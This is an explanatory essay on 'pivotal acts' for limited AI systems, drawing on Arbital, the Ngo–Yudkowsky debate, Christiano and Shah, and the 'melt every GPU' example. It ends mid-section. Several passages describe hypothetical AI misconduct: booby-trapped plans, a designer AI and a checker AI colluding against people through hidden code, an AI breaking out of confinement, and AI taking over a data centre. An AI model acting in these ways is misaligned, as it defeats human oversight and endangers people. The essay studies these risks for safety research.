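# Proposed decisive tasks for a limited AI system, and why critics call them unsafe or insufficient

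## What counts as a decisive task and a limited system

A decisive task is a job whose completion would greatly raise the chance that humanity survives advanced AI. Most of the literature calls it a "pivotal act", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote up in 2015. A limited AI is a system whose builders have restricted what it can do, think about or affect to make it safer to build. People discuss the two ideas together because of the hope that developers who don't know how to make a very powerful AI safe might still be able to make a restricted one safe, and that the restricted one might be enough for a single job that ends or sharply reduces the danger.

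The danger comes from the number of developers as much as from the technology. Several are building ever stronger systems to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has shown how to align such a system, which means making it pursue what its operators intend even when it is able to do otherwise. A cautious developer can hold back its own AI but not anybody else's. If a misaligned AI could kill or disempower everyone, one careless or unlucky developer is enough to cause that outcome. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 forum post, gives the argument in three steps: alignment is unsolved; nobody can use an unaligned AI to stop others from building one; so somebody eventually runs an unaligned AI and humanity dies. Most proposals for a decisive task challenge the second step. Yudkowsky (2017) wrote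 in *Minimality principle* that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the AGIs right behind it from destroying the world six months later.

### The guarded definition

Yudkowsky set out the term in *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a website where he was writing background reading for people who work on alignment. It defines pivotal acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year horizon excludes events that matter a great deal now but don't change the long-run outcome. An act can qualify by securing a win outright or by drastically raising the probability of one.

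A "pivotal" event could originally be a win or a disaster, so an AI that converted the galaxies into paperclips was as pivotal as one that saved everybody. This made questions such as "How hard is the easiest pivotal act?" ambiguous, since saving the world is probably much harder than wrecking it. By late 2021 researchers had narrowed the word to the good events. Arbital now calls the bad ones existential catastrophes and uses "astronomically significant events" for both. The term was reaching a larger audience around the same time. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalls hearing people discuss it only from 2020, and much more after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. Raemon thinks most of the newcomers picked the word up from context and never read the definition.

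This matters more than it would for ordinary jargon because Arbital marks the definition as "guarded". According to the wiki entry *guarded definition*, this means that a term is reserved for the narrow core of a concept because somebody expects pressure to stretch it. In the entry's example, Alice argues that people are part of nature, so shoppers choosing food are an instance of natural selection, and a programme in evolutionary biology should fund her supermarket study. Bob and his colleagues then adopt a new phrase, "ecologically natural selection", for cases like birds breeding in the wild. If Alice claims that the new phrase covers supermarkets too, the entry calls that an "extreme discourtesy". One commenter on the entry thought confusion was a more likely cause than bad manners. Another commenter, under Raemon's post, suggested that a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would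 have needed less guarding.

Money and careers give people a reason to stretch the term "pivotal act". A funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity might offer grants for "AI safety", and an applicant might prefer to write about robot trucks and unemployment because they know how to finish that paper. So the applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an arms race. Each link may hold. But trucking jobs are one of very many inputs into world growth, and Arbital treats a contribution to a large pool with many other contributors as the usual sign of a strained claim.

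A deck of cards illustrates the standard. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability; red aces are good and black aces are fatal. The many other cards are systems such as chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants. Researchers keep drawing cards until they draw an ace or some other card stops the game. A joker that permanently kept all the aces from being drawn would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A card that slowed the drawing by 1% would not be pivotal, nor would one that added or removed an ordinary card. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable" but not pivotal.

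In a shuffled deck with *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). The number of other cards and the speed of dealing don't affect it. Voice assistants are among those other cards. Companies may well build them first, but the deal would continue afterward, so consumers' preference for voice assistants over general AI doesn't show that companies will build them instead.

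It also bears on a dispute about delay. Raemon complains that people say "pivotal act" when they mean anything that holds AGI back for a few years or decades. A commenter replies that delay can qualify if it comes with some means of turning the extra years into a good outcome, so six years are enough if a second plan reliably works within that time. That seems right, and it means that a proposal to gain time also needs someone to use that time to secure a good outcome.

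The definition is still imprecise, because Arbital sets no threshold between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty. It concedes that qualitative categories would be unnecessary if there were reliable numbers for how much each intervention changes the odds, but it doesn't expect such numbers.

### How Arbital sorts its examples

Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts begins with enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than the smartest people alive now. The others are tasks for a limited AI. It might copy human minds into computers and run them at speeds closer to an AI's own. It might prevent every hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Or it might design nanotechnology that gives the AI's operators a direct route to one of the other results.

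The list of events that don't qualify includes a cure for cancer, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers), a billion dollars made on the stock market, and the loss of drivers' livelihoods to robotic cars. It also includes a very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points but doesn't work reliably on people who are already very bright. Two cases are borderline: a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120.

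These groups don't reflect how much good an event does, since a cure for cancer is in the same group as a stock-market win. Of the three examples that concern intelligence, raising some people's IQ by five points doesn't qualify, raising everyone's to at least 120 is borderline, and producing minds beyond the present human range qualifies. Arbital doesn't explain the ordering, but a plausible reason is that the world already has many people with an IQ of 120 and nobody beyond the present human range. The same reason fits the one case it argues at length, researchers uploaded into fast computers. They would be the only uploads in the world, and they could work on alignment without hurry for what amounts to decades or centuries. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, by contrast, would add to mathematics that many other people are already producing.

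World government is harder to classify. Unlike a cancer cure, it would affect AI developers directly. Perhaps it remains a borderline case because a monitoring regime stops the deal only while the regime lasts, and only for the projects it can find.

### Ways to limit a system

One way to limit an AI is to limit its goals. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A Task AGI can stop to ask its users what they meant. It needs only enough power for the job at hand, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Its builders also have less to explain to it. Conveying "cure cancer" without dead patients or other side effects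 is difficult, but it may be simpler than conveying everything that people value. Arbital considers the gain modest, a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that whoever gives the orders holds unusual power for as long as the system runs, and may be tempted to misuse it.

A bounded goal is hard to define precisely. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of the broomstick that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in Disney's sorcerer's apprentice. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal seems bounded in space, time and maximum score, yet a broomstick that maximizes its expected score would flood the workshop. Its expected score equals the probability that the cauldron is full enough by the deadline, which never reaches 1 because a camera may be faulty or a memory wrong. Another bucket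 always raises that probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring.

The repair is to accept any course of action π for which E[*U* | π] ≥ 0.95, meaning any plan that is at least 95% likely to fill the cauldron. The broomstick can then find such a plan, carry it out and stop. But the rule still permits plans that flood the workshop or destroy the world afterwards. Builders would also need to restrain side effects and bound every subprocess in the machine in the same way. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) lists problems of this sort, using the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without turning everything else it can reach into pink-painted cars.

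In the discussion beneath Arbital's entry on Task AGI, a critic objects that limiting an AI to bounded tasks would require people to take part in every medium-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The critic prefers a system that predicts what its users would order and acts on the prediction. The critic expects such a system to make ordinary, regrettable mistakes rather than fatal ones when it mispredicts, since even a crude model of people includes their wish not to die. The reply is that a powerful search for plans that users would approve may find a fatal plan that they would approve by mistake. The discussion doesn't settle this disagreement, which affects how much safety is gained by limiting a system to bounded tasks.

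A second kind of limit narrows the subject matter, so that the AI is brilliant at one thing and ignorant of the rest. This is harder than it sounds. Arbital's *Limited AGI* warns that a general intelligence has no separate hand-made modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders can't simply set the two at different strengths. Ability in one domain tends to come from machinery that serves them all. More ability is also useful for almost any goal, so the builders would have to block the system from acquiring it in a great many places.

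Builders could instead keep the AI from modelling human minds in any detail. Arbital calls the result a "behaviorist genie", after the behaviourist psychologists who avoided talk of what goes on inside people's heads. Such a system might understand materials well enough to invent nanotechnology but be unable to manipulate its operators psychologically. It would also avoid simulating people in such detail that the simulations were themselves sapient. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* lists this among the few open candidates for a restriction that improves safety and still lets the system do something decisive. But the system couldn't help much with working out what people value, and it would need a reliable way to notice whenever it was modelling a person, including when it was modelling something that people partly affect. A commenter there also argues that an AI that turns dangerous as soon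 as it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault that will show up elsewhere.

The last kind of limited system has restricted outputs. Arbital's *Oracle* defines an oracle as a system meant only to answer questions. Writers usually imagine it "boxed", or cut off from the world except for one narrow channel. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, then restricts the channel step by step until the machine can only prove theorems that people chose in advance.

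### The two tests

Arbital describes a central question for all such designs as which pivotal act an AI could perform, while leaving certain other things undone, that would make it "a whole lot safer to build" as a result. A proposal must therefore show both that the act is pivotal and that limiting the AI in this way makes it much safer.

A task passes the safety test if developers could run a system able to do it without risking catastrophe. A task that looks mild may fail because it needs a dangerous system. Yudkowsky argues more generally that the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the plan with the fewest risky physical actions. His example of dangerous thinking is a search for strategies across every domain the AI knows, which he would want to be rare and visible to the programmers.

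A task passes the sufficiency test if completing it would stop other developers' AI from causing catastrophe, or at least greatly change the odds. A developer could pass the safety test today with a rock that has "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, since the rock gives a correct answer, has no goals and will never deceive anyone. But the rock fails the sufficiency test because every other AI project would carry on as before. Arbital gives two examples of how people might stretch the definition, which is guarded to prevent this. One is the argument that the rock counts because a person could use it to smash the casing of a hostile superintelligence. The other is that Google Maps counts because it may get alignment researchers to work a little sooner.

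Real proposals can fail in the same way as the rock, especially when their proponents judge safety on one system and usefulness on another. An oracle that only answers questions seems much safer than an AI with its own nanotechnology. But a proponent asked how the oracle would save the world might answer that it could explain how to build an AI with its own nanotechnology. The proposal then relies on the safety of the first system and the usefulness of the second. Arbital's dialogue on the proof oracle therefore advises anyone with a restricted design to spell out exactly how they would use it, and predicts that the details will often show it to be either not very safe or not very useful. Yudkowsky later went further. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes a passage in which he claimed that no "pivotal weak act" exists. Such an act would be a task that passes both tests with a system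 that is safe by weakness, meaning that it is unable to do great harm whatever it aims at.

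## The argument that every task is either unsafe or insufficient

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for rejecting pivotal weak acts in two places. In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in a chat channel that MIRI had set up, with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, taking the more hopeful side. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He had fitted his answers in the debate to Ngo's questions, and he objected when people described any of them as his main argument. In logical order, the points from both places come to five premises:

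1. Other developers will have dangerous AI within months or a few years of the first one.
2. So the task must stop all of those developers.
3. People can't do this now, so the AI has to find something that people couldn't find for themselves.
4. An ability strong enough for that can also do dangerous things.
5. So no system that can do the task is safe by weakness.

In support of premise 1, Yudkowsky guessed in the debate that AGI would stay limited to a few developers for three months to two years at best. In his 2022 list, he wrote that five more developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. Some critics doubt that a single act has to stop everybody, but the case against limited AI in particular depends on premises 3 to 5.

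Yudkowsky uses these premises to give two standard answers to anyone who proposes using AI only for some job that seems safe. The first is that the job takes powerful thinking, so the system can't be kept safe by keeping it weak. The second, which he says he needs more often, is that doing only this job won't prevent a rival lab from destroying the world six months later.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team responded to each point on the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). One of the claims they agreed with most was that abilities spread beyond their intended use, which is the basis of premise 4. They were split on whether narrow AI is too weak to help and whether weak pivotal acts exist, and one of the claims they agreed with least was that a pivotal act is necessary. So a person can accept premise 4, at least as a general tendency, and still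 hope that a limited system will be enough.

### Whether people lack depth or time

Premise 3 starts from the claim that if people could work out how to stop every dangerous AI project, they could do it today without an AI. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he thinks a decisive task requires a system noticeably better than people at molecular-scale engineering. Otherwise, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people he could find and doing the task with them.

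He made the same challenge about AIs that only write plans for people to carry out. He said he can already build a very safe one, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A useful plan would be one that people couldn't have written, and to find it the AI would have to understand many complicated things and steer through them accurately. He thinks the danger comes from that search, no matter who carries out the plan.

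But people might fail to find something either because it takes thoughts that no person can think, or because it takes ten thousand researcher-years when the world has two years left and few researchers. An AI built to make up for a shortage of labour would need to be fast, cheap and numerous, but it wouldn't need to think more deeply than a good scientist.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to help in roughly this way, and has said that many kinds of limited system could plausibly speed up research and development a great deal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to the list, he predicts that well before AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they will contribute in small ways by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment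 research greatly. He doubts that an AI able to overpower everyone with nanotechnology would arrive in a world that otherwise looks like the present one, because earlier systems would by then have transformed research or killed people "in more boring ways".

Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how an AI would learn such a large task. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train a system to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, because each failure costs too much. The system would therefore have to do something far beyond anything it had practised. He adds that developers wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts at the decisive task itself, since other people would notice. Christiano replies that early systems will probably practise on smaller tasks with quick feedback. Large projects would then combine these abilities, with many people involved at first and fewer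 over time. If that works, no single system would have to go so far beyond its training by itself.

Part of Yudkowsky's own list supports Christiano's view. Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties is impossible in principle, and that human scientists could overcome them with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Fast AI researchers might supply something like the time but not the retries, because if an attempt killed everyone, no one would be left to try again. Extra labour would therefore help most with problems that researchers can study on harmless systems. Christiano thinks much of alignment is like this, and that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures before the first attempt that has to succeed. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

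Rivals would get the extra labour too. Christiano accepts that AI would bring forward both alignment and more capable systems, and he concedes that faster research "doesn't make the problem go away". Premise 3 still looks weaker than Yudkowsky suggests, because a job that people can't finish in two years may not need inhuman insight. Whether the extra labour makes a proposal sufficient depends on how much of it goes into making AI safe compared with making it more capable.

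### Whether useful abilities bring dangerous ones

Yudkowsky illustrates premise 4 with cars. An AI that learns to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, or could after a few alterations, because the two problems have nearly everything in common. Its builders might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect it to lack the ability just because they never trained it on blue ones. Yudkowsky believes that designing nanotechnology and manipulating people are connected in much the same way, although the connection is harder to see.

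Much of his evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes and scheming against each other, and their brains turned out to be capable of nuclear physics, though they were never selected for building nuclear power stations. Similarly, people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can design cars. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, against the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with him years earlier that AI would need separate training in many domains. GPT-3 handled a wide range of them with a fairly simple design.

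Ngo answered that although understanding the world and pursuing goals in it go together in people, developers might build AIs that understood much more than humans but were "significantly less agentic". Human brains evolved in bodies that had to survive all day, among other people who competed for power. Each person also has to relearn what their parents knew, which Ngo thought had made people more agentic than they would otherwise be. A network that learns mainly by predicting data has no such history. He imagined that an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be very good at finding patterns in the results, yet forget what it was doing if it ran for a month.

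Yudkowsky accepted that evolution and AI training differ in these ways. Part of his reply was that someone who doesn't know what proving theorems, chipping handaxes and manipulating people have in common will think these abilities are easier to separate than they are. Ngo said there is also an opposite bias, because people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any being able to see could also hear.

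That leaves the question of which abilities go together. Yudkowsky said he had a deeper theory about this but had repeatedly failed to explain it. Ngo found this unsatisfying. In comments that appear with a later exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo said he wanted a full explanation of the theory or some impressive predictions, so that he could tell whether it was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. That seems a fair request, because outsiders can't give much weight to a theory they can't examine.

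Yudkowsky's other reply can be judged without the theory. Ngo had described an AI that receives an imaginary situation and a goal and returns a plan, without trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But if users described the actual world to it, the same system would produce plans for the actual world. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, said writing a plan still differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky said the planner was only one line of code away from a system that would act. He later compared looking for a system that is weak enough to be safe but can still do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water".

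This argument works well against an AI that produces a strategy, but less well against one that produces a prediction or a measurement, as some scientific work does. Yudkowsky thought science was riskier than pure mathematics because people must be able to understand and judge its results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means planning actions for their effects. An AI that only read data from a particle collider, without having built or run it, would not have to do that planning. He called this a real structural difference, but he knew of no decisive task that an AI could do that way.

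Ngo thought that an AI could have a limited ability to plan actions for their effects, and that good science needed much less of this ability than running a company did. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the underlying machinery, just as making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century wouldn't have been much easier than making millions. This comparison holds only if planning is an all-or-nothing capability like vaccine manufacture, which Ngo disputed.

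Ngo and Yudkowsky had a little more evidence about memory. Ngo suggested training agents in settings where a long attention span brings no benefit, so that they never develop one. Yudkowsky recalled that an earlier language model, Transformer-XL, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and then worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one. A limit that holds during training may not hold afterwards, so builders who rely on one would have to test it.

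In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, tries to explain why an AI that is good at science would be expected to have goals. He argues that new scientific work requires being very selective about what to think about, because most lines of thought lead nowhere. If an AI is strategic about its own thoughts, he argues, it will be hard to keep it from being strategic about the outside world. By "goals" he means only that a system steers toward outcomes. It doesn't need a humanlike will or a model of itself, and it doesn't need hands, because people can do physical work for it. This makes Ngo's distinction harder to use, because a system could seem quite passive and still have goals in Bensinger's sense.

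Still, a system that is strategic about its own reasoning isn't necessarily strategic about the world. A chess program selects which moves to examine but has no plans beyond the board. Bensinger could answer that frontier science, unlike chess, is about the world. That is true, but it means the danger depends on the subject matter as well as the difficulty of the work.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a more serious counterexample to a universal version of premise 4. Yudkowsky had long expected a superintelligence to solve protein folding. He admitted to Ngo that he couldn't have predicted a program with less general intelligence than a human would do it by 2021. He said that if designing the right nanomachines took the same kind of thinking, people might safely do it with an AlphaFold 3. He doubted that the two problems were so alike. But he called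 a narrow nanoengineer, one that never learns enough about the wider world to notice the people in it, one of the more plausible miracles anybody could name in advance.

Premise 4 is a forecast about what current methods will produce first. Yudkowsky said that someone could in principle build a red-car driver that cannot drive blue cars, but he expects developers to stumble on the more general system before they learn how to build the narrow one.

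In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on. Ngo expected AI to become better at research than people of low intelligence before AGI arrived. Those people are general intelligences too, and he thought the gap between them and Einstein was narrow. He therefore thought it would be odd if narrow AI's research ability peaked within that gap. Yudkowsky suspected it would peak lower, below people at the tenth percentile. He also thought it would be strange to have a long period in which AIs could hold humanlike conversations and run their own corporations but weren't much good at science. However, he allowed that a model might debate economics with a professor by repeating points it had read, and Ngo noted that Yudkowsky's view didn't rule out narrow AIs writing papers that reviewers liked. This makes the forecast hard to check against what models have done since.

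A more direct test of premise 4 would be to train an AI intensively on one science, keep material about people and computer security out of its training, and then check whether it could manipulate people or hack computers anyway. If it could, Yudkowsky's forecast would look much stronger. If it became an excellent scientist but remained very poor at both, that would favour Ngo, at least up to the level of ability tested.

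### Safe by design

If premise 4 is right, every system able to do a decisive task could also do great harm. None of these systems would then be safe because of weakness, which is all that premise 5 claims. They could still be safe for some other reason. A surgeon is able to kill a patient, and patients rely on the surgeon's aims and training. Yudkowsky grants this, and compares an AI doing a decisive task to a nuclear core, which will melt down unless somebody actively maintains the design features that prevent it. His 2022 list assumes that survival requires somebody to align a system powerful enough for one very large task.

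Yudkowsky would accept a system that did the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods are nowhere near even that. He argues that developers can train a system only while its mistakes are survivable, and that its alignment then has to hold the first time it operates at a dangerous level. Christiano objects that AI training involves no such sudden jump, since developers can keep training the system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. One of the DeepMind researchers similarly asked why anybody would rely on good behaviour carrying over from safe conditions to dangerous ones when they could train for it in the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky answers that developers can't train a system by seeing which of its outputs kill the operators.

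Bensinger considers two ways of restraining such a system. The first is to train it to stop thinking whenever it approaches a dangerous topic. But topics overlap in any realistic problem, nobody knows how to specify which ones are dangerous, and a filter strict enough to be safe might make the system far less capable. The second is to make it try less hard in general. This would also make it less effective, and a system with mild aims may still prefer to build a successor that isn't mild.

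Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thinks that restraints like these don't have to work forever. Suppose a decisive task requires ability level *T*, and a system with bad aims could kill everyone at level *F*. A system can be capable of the task but too weak to kill everyone only if *T* < *F*. Yudkowsky claims that *F* ≤ *T* for every task that would be enough. Shah argues that many imperfect measures raise *F*. For example, if an AI only states plans and people carry them out, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that those people don't see where it leads. He thought it "non-trivially probable" that such measures would prevent extinction up to the level of ability that a pivotal act needs.

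Yudkowsky objects that plans powerful enough to save the world in human hands are powerful enough to destroy it, and that an AI limited to weaker plans would be useless. A measure that raises *F* may also raise *T*. For example, if the AI is allowed to propose only plans that people can follow, it may need to be considerably cleverer to find one that works. How much cleverer depends on how well people can check its plans. Yudkowsky thinks that no output people could check would be powerful enough. Christiano considers this overconfident, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to verify an idea than to come up with it. The two thresholds also treat ability as a single quantity, which AlphaFold 2 shows it isn't. A system may be far above *T* in the one skill a task needs and harmless in the rest.

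Shah is also less worried about bad aims. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will by default have goals catastrophically different from humanity's, though he finds the suggestive arguments good enough to justify a lot of work on preventing that outcome. If he is right, a powerful system might pass the safety test with only a moderate effort at alignment, and its builders would have less reason to look for a weak one.

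### What a failed search can show

Yudkowsky says that people have looked for pivotal weak acts and found none because "nothing like that exists". A failed search is evidence for this but not proof, and its weight depends on how likely the search was to find such an act if one existed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that one exists. The failed search lowers that to about 17% if it had an 80% chance of finding a real one, but only to about 44% if it had a 20% chance.

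The search for a safe and sufficient task may not have been thorough. Christiano says that society has put very little total effort into alignment. MIRI failed to find a formula for an AI that accepts correction from its operators, and he regards this as weak evidence that the goal is unworkable. The failure to find a pivotal weak act seems to be similarly weak evidence that none exists, since even fewer people have looked for one. Yudkowsky also hasn't disclosed his preferred task. He uses melting every GPU as a stand-in because he considers all the real options politically unacceptable. Other people therefore can't check his best candidate or try to find a weaker version of it.

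One reply to the objection avoids the search by claiming that an AI that is harmless because it is weak can do only what a committed group of people could do without it. This repeats premise 3, and AlphaFold 2 is an exception because it was weak in most respects yet did what groups of able people had not managed.

Another reply is that rival labs have roughly the same defences as the developer's own lab, so a system able to disrupt their projects against their will could presumably disrupt its developer's project too, and might take control of the data centre it runs in. This is persuasive about tasks that work by force, but it applies much less to a task that gives other developers something they want, such as a cheap way to make their own systems safe.

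Most of the DeepMind researchers who agreed that weak pivotal acts don't exist attached a condition. One agreed if "pivotal act" means a sudden, powerful move that changes the whole situation, and another if the act must prevent any other AGI from being built. A colleague disagreed, saying there might be technical solutions that don't involve much general-purpose agency. Premise 2, like the conditional answers, requires the act to stop every other developer. Arbital's definition is looser. It would count a change from a 10% to a 90% chance of a good outcome as pivotal even if other developers carried on. An argument that no weak system can stop every other developer therefore doesn't rule out a weak system that improves the odds that much.

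## Nanomachines that melt every GPU

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip first designed for drawing images on a screen. Each point of an image needs much the same arithmetic, so a GPU has thousands of small units that calculate at the same time, whereas a computer's central processor (CPU) has a few fast ones. This design also suits training a neural network, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, because most of the multiplications don't have to wait for one another. Developers train their largest models on many thousands of connected GPUs. Few factories can make these chips, and no company can train a large model without them or similar chips, so GPUs are the natural first target for anyone who wants to halt every AI project at once.

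In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky worded his best-known example of a decisive task as "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." Nanosystems are molecular-scale machines. Self-replicating ones copy themselves using material around them, and open-air ones work outside a sealed laboratory.

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes burning all GPUs as a "mild overestimate" of the power someone would need to stop others from destroying the world within six months or three years. He doesn't recommend doing it. If it were not an overestimate, he notes, it would be the smallest sufficient task and therefore the right answer. He says the task he has in mind is easier to align. The GPU example lets him discuss how extreme a sufficient task would be without defending a real one.

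He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how a proposal would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He says the proposed system often couldn't do anything that powerful, or wouldn't be easy to align if it could.

The phrase "melt every GPU" omits most of the proposed task. Yudkowsky later said that the act counts if the machines melt all the GPU farms and then prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development until somebody unlocked it. Another of his versions covers clusters of more than four GPUs and includes surviving the reaction of governments and interest groups. One reader had taken the phrase to mean a single event, which seemed far too weak because the police would jail the culprits and companies would build new chips. After hearing the longer version, the reader agreed that the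 task would be strong enough but thought it much harder than the phrase suggests.

### Where the danger arises

Somebody has to design the machines, manufacture the first ones and get them to spread. The machines then have to recognise GPUs, leave everything else undamaged and keep working while people try to get rid of them.

The ability to design and manufacture nanomachines makes the AI itself dangerous. If useful abilities do bring dangerous ones, an AI that can design something to take apart computer chips can also design something to take apart other things. *AGI Ruin*'s first example of a system whose alignment has to be right on the first try is an AI that can build a nanosystem and has permission to. A mistake could therefore be fatal before any GPU has melted.

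Yudkowsky has described how he would limit an AI for a simpler job of this kind. It would think only about nanotechnology and one application of it, and never about AI design, its programmers or any other mind. If it began to reason about minds, an alarm would go off and the operators would shut down the whole line of research. If they only interrupted that train of thought and carried on, he expects a later one, perhaps the twentieth, would escape detection and the AI would kill them. He still expects this design to fail, though he thinks it is much safer than a group of AIs that watch one another for deception.

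The restriction suits the design step, which is physics and chemistry, but it is harder to keep for the rest of the job. One critic argued that the AI would have to understand people well enough to foresee a commando raid or a missile strike on its operators. A defender of the example replied that the AI could first build what the team needed to move deep underground, or to the Moon with ten years of supplies, and then wouldn't need to model its opponents. The critic was partly persuaded. But a Moon base is a large extra project, and the defender had also said that an extra six months of work could turn success into failure.

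The remaining steps would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its operators wanted. Once the machines spread in the open, nobody can supervise each one. They copy themselves, so a faulty machine that can still reproduce will pass on its fault. A commenter on a similar proposal, for nanomachines that destroy only dangerous AIs, thought it much more likely that error correction would fail somewhere and the machines would start eating other things.

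The nanomachines also need a rule for what to melt. The same kind of chip may be in a data centre, a games console or a hospital scanner, and Google's tensor processing units train large models but aren't GPUs. A rule based on computing power might have to exempt people. One sceptic imagined an order to destroy anything that can perform more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, "except humans, of course", and some estimates put the human brain at around that figure.

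Almost nothing the machines encounter will be a GPU, so even a very small error rate could do a lot of harm. If they examine a trillion objects and mistake one in a billion for a GPU, they will wrongly destroy a thousand things. Yudkowsky himself says they would have to move all over the Earth's surface, find the GPU farms and avoid damaging people or vital infrastructure. He considers this a needlessly large alignment problem, which is his main reason for thinking the GPU task is a bad choice.

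Mistakes are harder to correct because the nanomachines must keep working. If they can survive several governments' efforts to remove them, they may also survive their makers' attempt to do so after finding a fault. The makers could keep a secret off switch, but anyone who stole it could shut the machines down, and a faulty copy might not respond to it.

### A plan for people to check

A cautious developer might ask the AI only for a plan, which people would examine before they built anything. A commenter on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky pointed out that the plan might still be a booby trap, or the AI might do something dangerous while searching for a plan.

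A booby-trapped plan appears to describe machines that melt GPUs, but the machines would do something else. The developer could stop worrying about this if there were good reason to believe that the AI was trying to do what it had been asked, but one commenter said that this would require solving the whole alignment problem. Otherwise, people have to recognise a bad plan by reading it, even though they couldn't write a good one themselves.

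Christiano's general point that checking an idea is easier than having it offers some hope, but nanomachines seem an unfavourable case for it. The reviewers would have to establish that the machines melt GPUs and never do anything worse, in any environment and after any number of copies. A trial in a sealed chamber would expose machines that were dangerous immediately, but not machines that became dangerous only after release. *AGI Ruin* makes a related point with an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the whole design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. Yudkowsky uses this comparison for manipulation of the human mind, but it fits any design that relies on unfamiliar science.

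The developer could have a second AI check the first one's plan. Yudkowsky objects that the two AIs might cooperate against the people. In his example, the AI that designs the machines secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the AI that checks them secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the plan. It could also hide code in the plan for a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between them. The checker would have to be clever enough to verify the commitment or read the hidden code, and Yudkowsky says that AIs of human-level intelligence could not make a deal based on such a commitment. A weaker checker would be less able to make either deal, but it would also be more likely to miss a trap.

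Another commenter thought an honest plan for the wrong thing was a more central danger than either of these. People might ask for machines that melt every GPU, forget to mention some consequence they would hate, and get exactly what they asked for. Inspecting the plan would help only if somebody thought of the consequence while reading it.

The danger during the search doesn't depend on the plan. Like Bensinger, the first commenter thought that an AI searching for new insights has to direct its own thinking. It might, for example, set itself the smaller goal of learning more about the chemistry of boron. It could pursue that goal through a harmless internal step, such as rereading an article, or through an external one, such as taking over more computers. The commenter said that nobody knows how to make a powerful agent that reliably keeps to internal steps. So the AI might break out of its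 confinement before it had produced a plan for anyone to read.

A developer can reduce this risk by cutting the AI off from networks and limiting its running time. These measures would make it harder for the AI to act on the outside world, but wouldn't remove its reasons for doing so. They would also prevent it from running experiments, so if designing nanomachines takes many rounds of laboratory work, the AI may not be able to finish the plan.

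### How many chips the machines would have to destroy

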